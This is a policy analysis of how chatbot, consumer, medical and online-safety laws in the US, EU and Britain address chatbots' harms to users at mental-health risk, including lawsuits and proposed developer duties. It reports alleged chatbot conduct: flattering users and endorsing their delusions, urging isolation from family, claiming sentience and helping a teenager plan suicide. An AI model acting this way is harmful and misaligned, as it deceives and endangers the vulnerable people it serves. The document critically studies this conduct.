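New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does. According to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the system must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could rely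 on this exemption even if many people regularly confide in the chatbot, because the exemption depends on how the company designs and markets the product.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires companion chatbots to notify users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours. This could help someone who has begun to think of the chatbot as a person. It does little for someone who believes a conscious machine has chosen them, since that person already knows it is not human.

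Only the attorney general enforces the law. Under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* provisions, penalties can reach $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a violation that lasts a year. A small company might not survive that, but the largest developers could easily pay it. They may care more that the attorney general can also ask a court to stop the violation.

In October 2026 New York added a stricter law that, from 1 January 2027, bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Developers must offer several ways to check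 age, including at least one that does not rely on government identification.

### The other state laws of 2026

Oregon and Washington passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds that both keep the core of SB 243 and go further. In Oregon, a chatbot must offer "additional intervention" if a user continues to express distress. The law does not define that phrase, so an operator cannot tell whether a second hotline message is enough or a person has to step in. An earlier Virginia bill, which did not pass, would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations.

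Washington's crisis protocol also covers eating disorders. For minors, the state restricts chatbots from giving excessive praise, discouraging breaks or encouraging isolation from family. These restrictions come close to regulating sycophancy, but they don't cover adults. FPF points out that the law does not define "excessive praise", so developers will have to guess what counts as excessive.

| Law | In force | Adults it protects directly | Who can take the operator to court |
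|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Those who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Injured people |
| California SB 1119 | January 2027, most duties from July | None | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | Those who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Attorney general |
| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | None | Attorney general |
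| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Those who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Individuals |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | The same, and those with signs of an eating disorder | Individuals, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds Nebraska and Idaho, whose similar laws take effect in July 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey of laws enacted by the middle of the year, found that all of them require operators to respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats of violence to others, and Georgia, like Washington, also covers self-harm related to eating disorders. MultiState mentions no state whose protocol covers delusions or mania. It lists chatbots' claims to be sentient among the things that states restrict to protect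 minors, and it notes that some states apply their restrictions to all users to avoid checking ages.

A California bill, described in CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026), would have made chatbots pause for 20 minutes when a user of any age seemed to intend harm to themselves or others. The system would have had to judge the context and not just look for keywords. The bill reached the state Senate in May 2026. A pause could interrupt a dangerous exchange, but it could also leave someone alone in a crisis, the risk that Morrin and colleagues see in abrupt refusals.

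FPF cites the federal SAFE Bots Act, GUARD Act and CHAT Act, all mainly about minors, as signs of growing support for regulation. Levy wrote in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, which leaves the states to write most of the rules.

### Why medical-device rules seldom apply

Many people use general-purpose chatbots as therapists, but developers usually do not have to prove that the chatbots are safe for this purpose. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells an app to treat depression may need to show regulators evidence that it is safe and effective. Developers of general-purpose chatbots usually avoid this requirement because they sell them for writing, coding, research and conversation, and the intended purpose does not change when users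 discuss their depression.

A developer could lose this advantage by advertising its chatbot as a treatment for anxiety. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid medical claims, even when they know people use their products for mental health. Tennessee also forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick. WashU Law lists that law as in force since 1 July 2026. It may prevent some users from trusting a chatbot too much, but it does not require anyone to test the chatbot's responses.

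As a result, the least specialised chatbots, which have by far the most users, face the lightest medical regulation. Unlike drug companies, their developers do not have to pass on reports of suspected psychiatric harm to a medicines regulator.

### The European Union: a ban on exploiting some vulnerabilities

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the developer did not intend this. National authorities enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

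Someone with long-standing schizophrenia could probably rely on the word "disability". It is much less clear whether the word covers someone who is newly bereaved, short of sleep or in an unrecognised first episode of mania, since EU law generally treats disability as a long-term impairment. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also leave out loneliness, because anyone can be lonely.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also protects credulous people, but only in their economic behaviour. The AI Act covers any behaviour but does not list credulity as a vulnerability. If a chatbot persuaded a grieving, sleepless user to cut off her family, she might fall outside both laws.

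A developer could also argue that a chatbot which flatters everyone does not "exploit" anyone's disability. The best answer is that the ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company that knows its design worsens psychotic illness should not escape the ban because the same design pleases other people. Article 5(1)(a) protects people whether or not they are vulnerable, but only against subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which may not include ordinary sycophancy.

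### Britain: covered by some features and not others

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social media and search engines. In 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained that the Act covers chatbots in some cases, such as when users can share their own chatbots with other people or when the chatbot searches several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot that has neither feature could fall outside the Act, although delusions are most likely to grow in such conversations. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

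Those duties can protect suicidal adults, because encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in Britain. They do little for adults with delusions, because agreeing with a delusion is not a crime. Parliament dropped a proposal to make large platforms deal with content that is legal but harmful to adults, partly because of concern about free speech. Children get broader protection on the services the Act covers. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but individuals cannot claim compensation under the Act.

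### Lawsuits by families and users

The first prominent American case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. She sued the company and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply because the app was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Her ruling let the case continue but did not establish that the app caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeal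 court could decide these questions.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their 16-year-old son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The company argued that he was already at risk, that he had broken its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

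The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is right, both sides' figures suggest that the software detected the danger many times. The two sides disagree about whether repeated referrals were enough. A court may also have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has detected. Hundreds of flags on one account are much harder to dismiss as mistakes than a single flag.

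Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and three came from adults who alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. California's courts have since coordinated suits over ChatGPT in proceeding No. 5431, so one judge can decide legal questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and supervise the exchange of evidence. The plaintiffs don't have to fight separately for the same internal documents, but each must still prove what caused their own injury.

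In early 2026 Darian DeCruise, a college student from Georgia, sued OpenAI in San Diego over the design of ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot convinced him he had a special spiritual destiny and urged him to withdraw from other people. He was later treated in hospital and diagnosed with bipolar disorder. OpenAI cannot cite its rules for minors in its defense, because DeCruise is an adult, but it could argue that bipolar disorder often begins at about his age, with or without a chatbot. If his account is accurate, a safeguard for users with a known diagnosis would not have helped him, because he was diagnosed only afterwards.

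Two other defences look weaker for chatbots than for social media. Section 230 covers what other people post, so it fits poorly when the company's own product writes the messages. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents developers from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

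### Lawsuits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT posed safety risks to its users. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. British Columbia sued in September, and there are dozens of private suits. Arizona's governor had vetoed a chatbot bill a few months before the state's attorney general sued.

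The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also allege OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They further allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI.

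This approach could help at-risk adults more than most of the new statutes do. The states accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as hurting children, so a court order or settlement could cover delusions in users of any age. But it might protect only teenagers, as the time limits in the Meta agreement do.

OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures are weak evidence about the alleged harm. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for 8 hours, the average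 would still be under 15 minutes.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law nationally. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

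The FTC's general powers also cover adults. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. People losing touch with reality may be unable to protect themselves, which strengthens the case that the injury was not reasonably avoidable. The FTC would still have to weigh the harm to a few users against the benefits to many, and to show that the practice probably caused the harm. A deception claim does not require that weighing. If a company told the public that its chatbot handled mental health crises safely when its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could act without establishing how many people became ill.

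### Which duties depend on knowing that a user is at risk?

Most of the current duties do not require a developer to know that a particular user is vulnerable:

| Duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Have a crisis protocol (California, New York, Oregon, Washington) | Offering a covered chatbot |
| Remind users that the chatbot is not human (New York, Washington) | Starting or continuing a conversation |
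| Avoid deceiving the public (federal and state consumer law) | The company's own statements and omissions |
| Avoid exploiting a listed vulnerability (EU AI Act) | The system's aim or effect, whether or not the developer knows the user |
| Avoid a defective design or inadequate warning (product liability) | In most states, a danger to users that the developer knew or should have known about |
| Refer a user to a crisis service | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
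| Give a child a direct crisis line or notify a linked parent (Adam's Law) | The operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat |
| Take reasonable care of a particular user (negligence) | Foreseeable harm; knowledge of that user's condition strengthens the claim |

The duties in the last three rows depend on what the developer detects or should detect about a user, and their exact wording affects how hard the developer has to look. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, so an operator cannot avoid the duty by switching off its detector. Adam's Law requires a parental alert only once the operator has determined that a threat exists, which gives a careless company less reason to look, although the audits may expose its failure to do so.

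California requires operators to treat a user of unknown age as a child, so they can't avoid the rules for children by not checking. None of the state laws has a similar rule for psychiatric vulnerability. A developer doesn't break any of their crisis rules by never checking whether an adult is becoming delusional. If it does check, it creates records that a plaintiff could use to prove what it knew.

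## What duties should developers bear toward users at risk?

Researchers and doctors have proposed duties that go well beyond the current laws. Developers would have to measure psychiatric harm, report it and open their data to researchers, warn users, remove features known to trigger illness, intervene when a user is in crisis, and pay the people their products harm. Other industries already bear versions of these duties, but under conditions that chatbots only partly meet:

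| | Does the product stay the same? | Can anyone measure the dose? | Does anyone stand between product and user? | Is the trigger known? | Does revenue depend on harmed users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes | Yes, from prescriptions | Usually a prescriber | Yes, the drug | Rarely |
| Gambling | Mostly | Yes, in money lost | No, but the operator sees every bet | Partly | Heavily |
| Social media | No | Roughly, in hours | Parents, for some teenagers | Disputed | Partly, through advertising |
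| Flashing images | Yes, once finished | Yes, in flashes per second | The broadcaster | Yes | No |
| Chatbots | No | Roughly, in hours and messages | Usually nobody | Partly | A little, but more with advertising |

Chatbot companies' financial incentives toward their heaviest users may be changing. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in the same amount whether they chat for ten minutes a day or ten hours, and costs more to serve at ten hours. Advertisers pay for attention, so advertising makes the ten-hour user valuable. OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants Congress to ban advertising on mental health chatbots, especially for minors, according to MedCity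 News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Such a ban would miss most of the problem if it left out general-purpose chatbots, where far more people talk about their mental health.

### Measuring harm

The FDA can order a drug company to study a suspected side effect. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) goes further for chatbots, proposing that regulators treat ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as high-risk products, like medical devices, and require scientific evaluation of their effects on public health before release.

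This precedent fits chatbots poorly because they change so often. Detecting a 50% increase in first episodes of psychosis would require following about 580,000 people for a year, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Tests before release therefore can't replace monitoring afterwards. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, Whyte similarly argues on behalf of the AMA, which he leads, that developers should keep evaluating how their tools affect users, since a single approval cannot cover a product that keeps changing.

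Chatbots are easier to study than medicines in one respect. A developer's logs record every message, with the time and the model version, whereas a pharmacy record shows that a patient collected the tablets but not whether they took them.

Developers have so far offered outside researchers money more readily than data. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, point out that individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. OpenAI's whole fund would pay for about three grants of that size. Small studies are likely to be inconclusive, and Matias and Epps worry that a company can then cite the uncertainty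 in its defence.

Matias and Epps suggest that AI companies give 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, a share based on the Human Genome Project. That would be $30 million to $50 million for every $1 billion a company spends on research, enough for a large cohort study. The money should go through a body that the companies do not control. In their own work, they found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money.

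### Reporting harm and opening the data

Bockting and colleagues also propose a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report suspected harm from chatbots, as they already can for medicines. The AMA wants developers to report serious incidents. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes classifying such reports by type of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features, without first having to decide whether the chatbot caused the problem. Existing collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news articles and so over-represent deaths and lawsuits.

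A register would be cheap and could reveal a pattern that staff at a single clinic would miss, but many of the reported cases would be coincidences. About 320,000 of ChatGPT's users would have a first episode of psychosis each year even if the chatbot affected nobody. If relatives reported just 1% of these episodes, the register would receive 3,200 reports a year. To make the reports useful, the form should include questions about which model the person used and when the first symptoms appeared, and a request for permission to obtain the chat logs. Developers would need to supply the number of users of each version, and each patient would need a coded identifier so that staff could remove duplicates.

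Drug companies must forward the reports they receive. A similar rule would matter even more for chatbots, because few users have a prescriber who might file a report. Many will complain to the developer or in the chatbot itself. Developers of specialised products have not set a good example. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots and found that few had monitored adverse events systematically.

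Researchers also need access to the public version of each chatbot, because the developer interface they usually test can lack its memory, personas and frequent updates. Stanford HAI (2025), a comment to the FDA from researchers at Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon, asks that companies open the public version to outside testing. The researchers also want a trusted third party to run the tests, and suggest following the US standards agency NIST, which tests facial recognition systems that companies submit. They welcome the annual crisis reports that California will require but want them to be more standardised and available to academics.

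The European Union has gone furthest on data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027. Slaughter and May explain that OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being, every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also give vetted researchers access to data.

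OpenAI can still ask for protection of trade secrets and confidential information, and it may argue that the rules for a search engine don't cover private conversations without a web search. The Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" makes that argument harder. Even full access would not include users' health records.

### Warning users

The AMA and several states want chatbots to tell users clearly that they are talking to a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, object that repeated reminders may not work and could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People in relationships with chatbots usually know their companion is not human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge or tease them. For an isolated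 person, a reminder that their only source of comfort is not a person could deepen the loneliness, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that it could even contribute to suicidal thoughts. Their paper is an opinion piece, and nobody has tested mandatory reminders in a trial large enough to settle the matter.

The allergy cases offer a better model. A person who knows that a product contains peanuts can avoid it, so a warning should give users a fact they lack and can act on. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine, but they may not know that it tends to agree with them, or that delusions have grown during weeks of long, late-night conversations.

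A doctor can read the warning on a box of antidepressants and watch the patient, but a chatbot warning, however well written, relies on the user to heed it. An expert quoted in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* doubts that mentally at-risk users can heed warnings on a screen. Relatives and doctors may be a better audience. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study of patient notes, told Aarhus University that chatbot use is risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that clinicians should discuss chatbot use with their patients.

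That advice would not have reached the man described in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026), who was in his twenties and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became manic and convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, although mania often begins at about that age without chatbot use. A friend who knew the signs might have noticed that something was wrong.

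### Designing out known triggers

Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* contains nine recommendations from researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin. Several concern design: chatbots should not be excessively sycophantic, should make clear that they are not sentient, and should not form romantic or platonic relationships with users.

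The limits on flashing images are the obvious precedent, but they worked because a machine can check whether an image flashes more than three times a second. "Excessive" sycophancy has no such numerical limit, and Morrin and colleagues add that there is rarely a single tipping point. A regulator could instead set a test, for example a maximum rate at which a chatbot endorses delusions in long simulated conversations, and let each developer decide how to pass it. The examiners would have to keep changing the conversations, because developers would otherwise train their models to do little more than pass the test.

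The evidence is stronger for some of the three design recommendations than for others. Few people lose anything when a chatbot stops agreeing that strangers are following them. A ban on platonic relationships with chatbots would take away something many lonely people value, and some users have become distressed when developers suddenly changed companion chatbots. The evidence for a ban is also weaker. Most of the people in the 19 chat logs came to believe that their chatbot was sentient and felt close to it, but none of the 19 had stayed well, so the logs offer no comparison with users who did. A sensible middle course is for the chatbot to deny being sentient whenever the question comes up, but not to remind a grieving person every few hours that it isn't.

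Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the developers' main objection in October 2025, when he said that restrictions meant to protect users' mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. This is a real loss when a novelist cannot get help with a dark scene, but it is a much weaker defence of flattery, which tends to please users whether or not it helps them.

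European regulators may soon decide how far a developer's duty to change a design extends. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act through features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because it had not properly assessed their risks to users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). If the Commission upholds that finding after Meta responds, it could make a similar case about sycophancy in ChatGPT.

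### Intervening in a crisis

British bookmakers must watch for signs of harm and contact customers who show them. Chatbot developers can monitor users just as closely, and both the AMA and the Stanford researchers want chatbots to connect users in crisis with human help. But closing a chatbot account could cut a user off from support in a way that closing a betting account does not, because a suicidal person may have told only the chatbot.

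Whyte would also bar chatbots from diagnosing or suggesting conditions such as anxiety or depression unless the FDA has reviewed the chatbot. If Congress wrote that rule broadly, it could hinder a good intervention. A chatbot would be suggesting a condition if it told a sleepless, elated user that their symptoms can be signs of mania and that they should see a doctor today. The law should allow a chatbot to name a danger such as mania as a reason to seek care.

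OpenAI favours letting adults arrange help in advance. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify when the user might need support. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists risks including privacy breaches and failure to send an alert in a critical situation.

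Alerting someone whom the user did not choose is harder to justify. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is more than 4 million people, and most of them were not in immediate danger. Developers can have a duty to respond well to all of them in the conversation, but they should be required to contact someone else only when the threat is imminent and a trained person has reviewed it.

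### Paying for harm

British gambling operators pay a levy towards treatment and research, but the people they harm still have to sue for compensation, as do people harmed by chatbots. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, because companies take more risks when they don't bear the cost. According to the article, current American law generally holds a developer liable only if it failed to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A developer that does all the usual tests may therefore owe nothing, even if those tests are poor.

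No-fault compensation pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. As the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) explains, an injured person can file a petition in the Court of Federal Claims against the government rather than the manufacturer, and in return manufacturers are shielded from lawsuits. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, funds the program.

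The programme's Vaccine Injury Table lists certain injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. If a case matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows another cause. Otherwise, the petitioner has to prove causation, according to PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List*. Officials called special masters decide the cases. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, which helps run the programme, states that about 60% of all compensation comes from negotiated settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

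The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, another American scheme, has no such presumption. It covers products used in emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. Claimants have only one year to apply and must provide "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of causation, which may not exist for a new product, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Liability for COVID-19 Vaccine Harms* (2022) points out. By June 2026 the scheme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or fewer than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims failed because people did not send the required medical records, so this percentage does not measure how many injuries were real. But a chatbot scheme with a similar standard of proof would probably pay almost nobody.

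Scholars have proposed no-fault schemes for other kinds of AI. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, recommends a state-backed scheme, modelled on vaccine compensation, for people harmed while companies test new AI under temporary legal exemptions. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, proposes one for patients injured by medical AI. Sie rejects strict liability for companies, arguing that tort law exists to remedy wrongs and that a patient whom nobody wronged has no claim under it. That argument is about what courts should do, so a legislature could still create a fund.

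The hardest part of setting up a chatbot compensation fund would be writing its table of covered injuries. Suppose a country has 100 million chatbot users, and 27,000 of them would have a first episode of psychosis each year even without chatbots. Suppose chatbots cause another 2,700 cases. Paying $100,000 to all 29,700 people would cost about $3 billion a year, or $30 per user, and ten of every eleven payments would go to people whose episodes chatbots did not cause.

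A narrower table could require intense use before the first symptoms, chat logs in which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the delusion, and a diagnosis within a few months. If 2,000 of the cases that chatbots caused and 2,000 of the others met those criteria, the fund would cost $400 million, or $4 per user. Half the payments would go to people whom chatbots had harmed, but another 700 such people would get nothing. Nobody has the data to choose such criteria well, and they would work only if developers had to preserve the logs and hand them over at the patient's request.

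Congress shielded vaccine makers because lawsuits were driving them out of a market that public health depends on. Chatbot developers are not leaving their market, so legislators have little reason to shield them too, and doing so would weaken the pressure on them to improve their designs. A fund could instead quickly pay modest sums that would be deducted from any later court award. Unlike the gambling levy, the levy for this fund could rise for developers whose chatbots do badly in independent tests.

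OpenAI disputes that it owes anything in the current lawsuits. It says the cases are complex and that the initial filings often leave out important circumstances, and it asks the public to reserve judgement while the courts establish the facts.

### How much proof should each duty need?

Developers can fairly object that nobody has proved how much illness chatbots cause. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with invented cases. Østergaard told Aarhus University that a causal link is difficult to prove. He still thinks there is enough evidence to stop leaving companies to decide whether their products are safe enough, and calls for regulation "at a central level". These positions are consistent, because different duties need different amounts of evidence:

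| Evidence | Duties it could justify | Cost if chatbots turn out to be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Credible case reports | Count users of each version, pass on reports, open data to vetted researchers | Money and staff time, with some risk to privacy |
| Tests in which a chatbot endorses delusions or mishandles suicidal messages | Correct those replies for everyone and refer users in crisis | Small, and a later update can undo the change |
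| Studies in which illness follows a particular kind of use | Specific warnings and default limits on that use | Moderate, because some people lose help they value |
| A controlled comparison that estimates attributable risk | A compensation fund and lasting restrictions | Large |

Although warnings cost little, they come later in the table because the boxed warning on antidepressants may have kept some young people from treatment. Courts could still compensate a person earlier if their logs and medical records were convincing.

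In a *Science* article that the University of Cambridge summarises, Amy Orben and Nathan Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research, independent scientists lack the data to establish cause, and governments then lack the evidence to regulate. They want policymakers to set a threshold of "minimum viable evidence" for testing a safeguard, and to lower it when a company obstructs research or hides its own safety tests.

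A company's secrecy is a good reason to inspect it or to test a cheap safeguard, but it does not make an unproven safeguard work. If a regulator imposed a measure that harmed users because their chatbot's developer had been secretive, it would be punishing them for the developer's conduct.

### Adults who want to be left alone

Protection can be paternalistic, especially towards a competent adult with a diagnosis. Someone with well-controlled bipolar disorder can sign a mortgage and should not need permission to discuss philosophy with a chatbot late at night. Safeguards that apply to everyone avoid singling this person out, and voluntary settings let them decide in advance what should happen if they become ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians explore with some patients a "digital safety care plan" that would restrict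 chatbot access during acute psychosis.

Restrictions that a person has not agreed to need more justification. The man in Østergaard's report entered hospital voluntarily, but staff later gave him sedatives against his will. Doctors can do this only within mental health law, after examining the patient. A chatbot developer sees only the user's messages, so it should not have comparable power to override an adult's choices. Seven months after his discharge, the man had no symptoms and was working full-time. A permanent risk flag on his account would by then have been wrong and insulting, so any restriction based on a temporary mental state should expire.

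Safeguards can also take away benefits. The Stanford researchers cite a finding that 24% of American adults have used AI models such as ChatGPT for mental health purposes. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that two specialised chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, help with depression and anxiety. Bockting and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a generative AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms, but clinicians reviewed all its messages, which would be impossible for ChatGPT.

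Suppose 10 million lonely people use a chatbot, 2 million of them feel noticeably better for it, and it seriously harms 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If a safeguard halved the harm but drove away 5% of those who benefit, it would spare 500 people, while 100,000 others would lose something they valued. The safeguard would be worthwhile only if the average serious harm were more than 200 times as bad as the average loss of comfort. Many people would accept that ratio for a death or a lasting psychosis, but not for a few days of odd beliefs. Making the chatbot less sycophantic would be much easier to defend if it drove away only 0.1% of those who benefit, so developers should have to measure benefits as well as harms.

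The Stanford researchers would require companies to offer a separate therapy version of their chatbots with stricter safeguards. This could preserve some of the benefits, but people who do not think of themselves as ill would stay with the ordinary version. The researchers assume that people will keep finding ways to use chatbots for support whatever the rules, and want regulation to focus on reducing harm.

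### Companies that do not look and users who leave

If developers must act only on the harms they know about, they have an incentive not to look for them. Matias and Epps cite a court ruling in Washington, D.C., according to which Meta's leaders pressed internal researchers to amend their work to limit the company's potential liability. A duty to measure harms, with fixed methods and outside checks, would remove much of a developer's choice over what it finds out. Legislators could also copy a rule from medicine, where a company can report a suspected side effect without admitting that its drug caused it. The rule should protect developers when they report a suspected harm, but not if they then decide to do nothing about it.

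Strict duties could also push users towards less careful products. Someone who misses being flattered can switch to another chatbot in a minute, or download a model and run it at home, where no company sees the conversation. British bookmakers make the same argument against financial checks. In both cases, the size of the effect depends on how unpleasant the safeguard is. A user will notice a demand for medical records but may not notice that a chatbot has stopped endorsing delusions.

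The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't apply to a companion app with 2 million devoted users. Expensive duties, such as linking chat logs to health records, make sense only for large companies. But a small developer can afford to pass on reports of harm, refer suicidal users to a crisis line and stop its chatbot from posing as a licensed therapist. If those duties applied to every developer, a user who left ChatGPT for a smaller rival would keep some protection.
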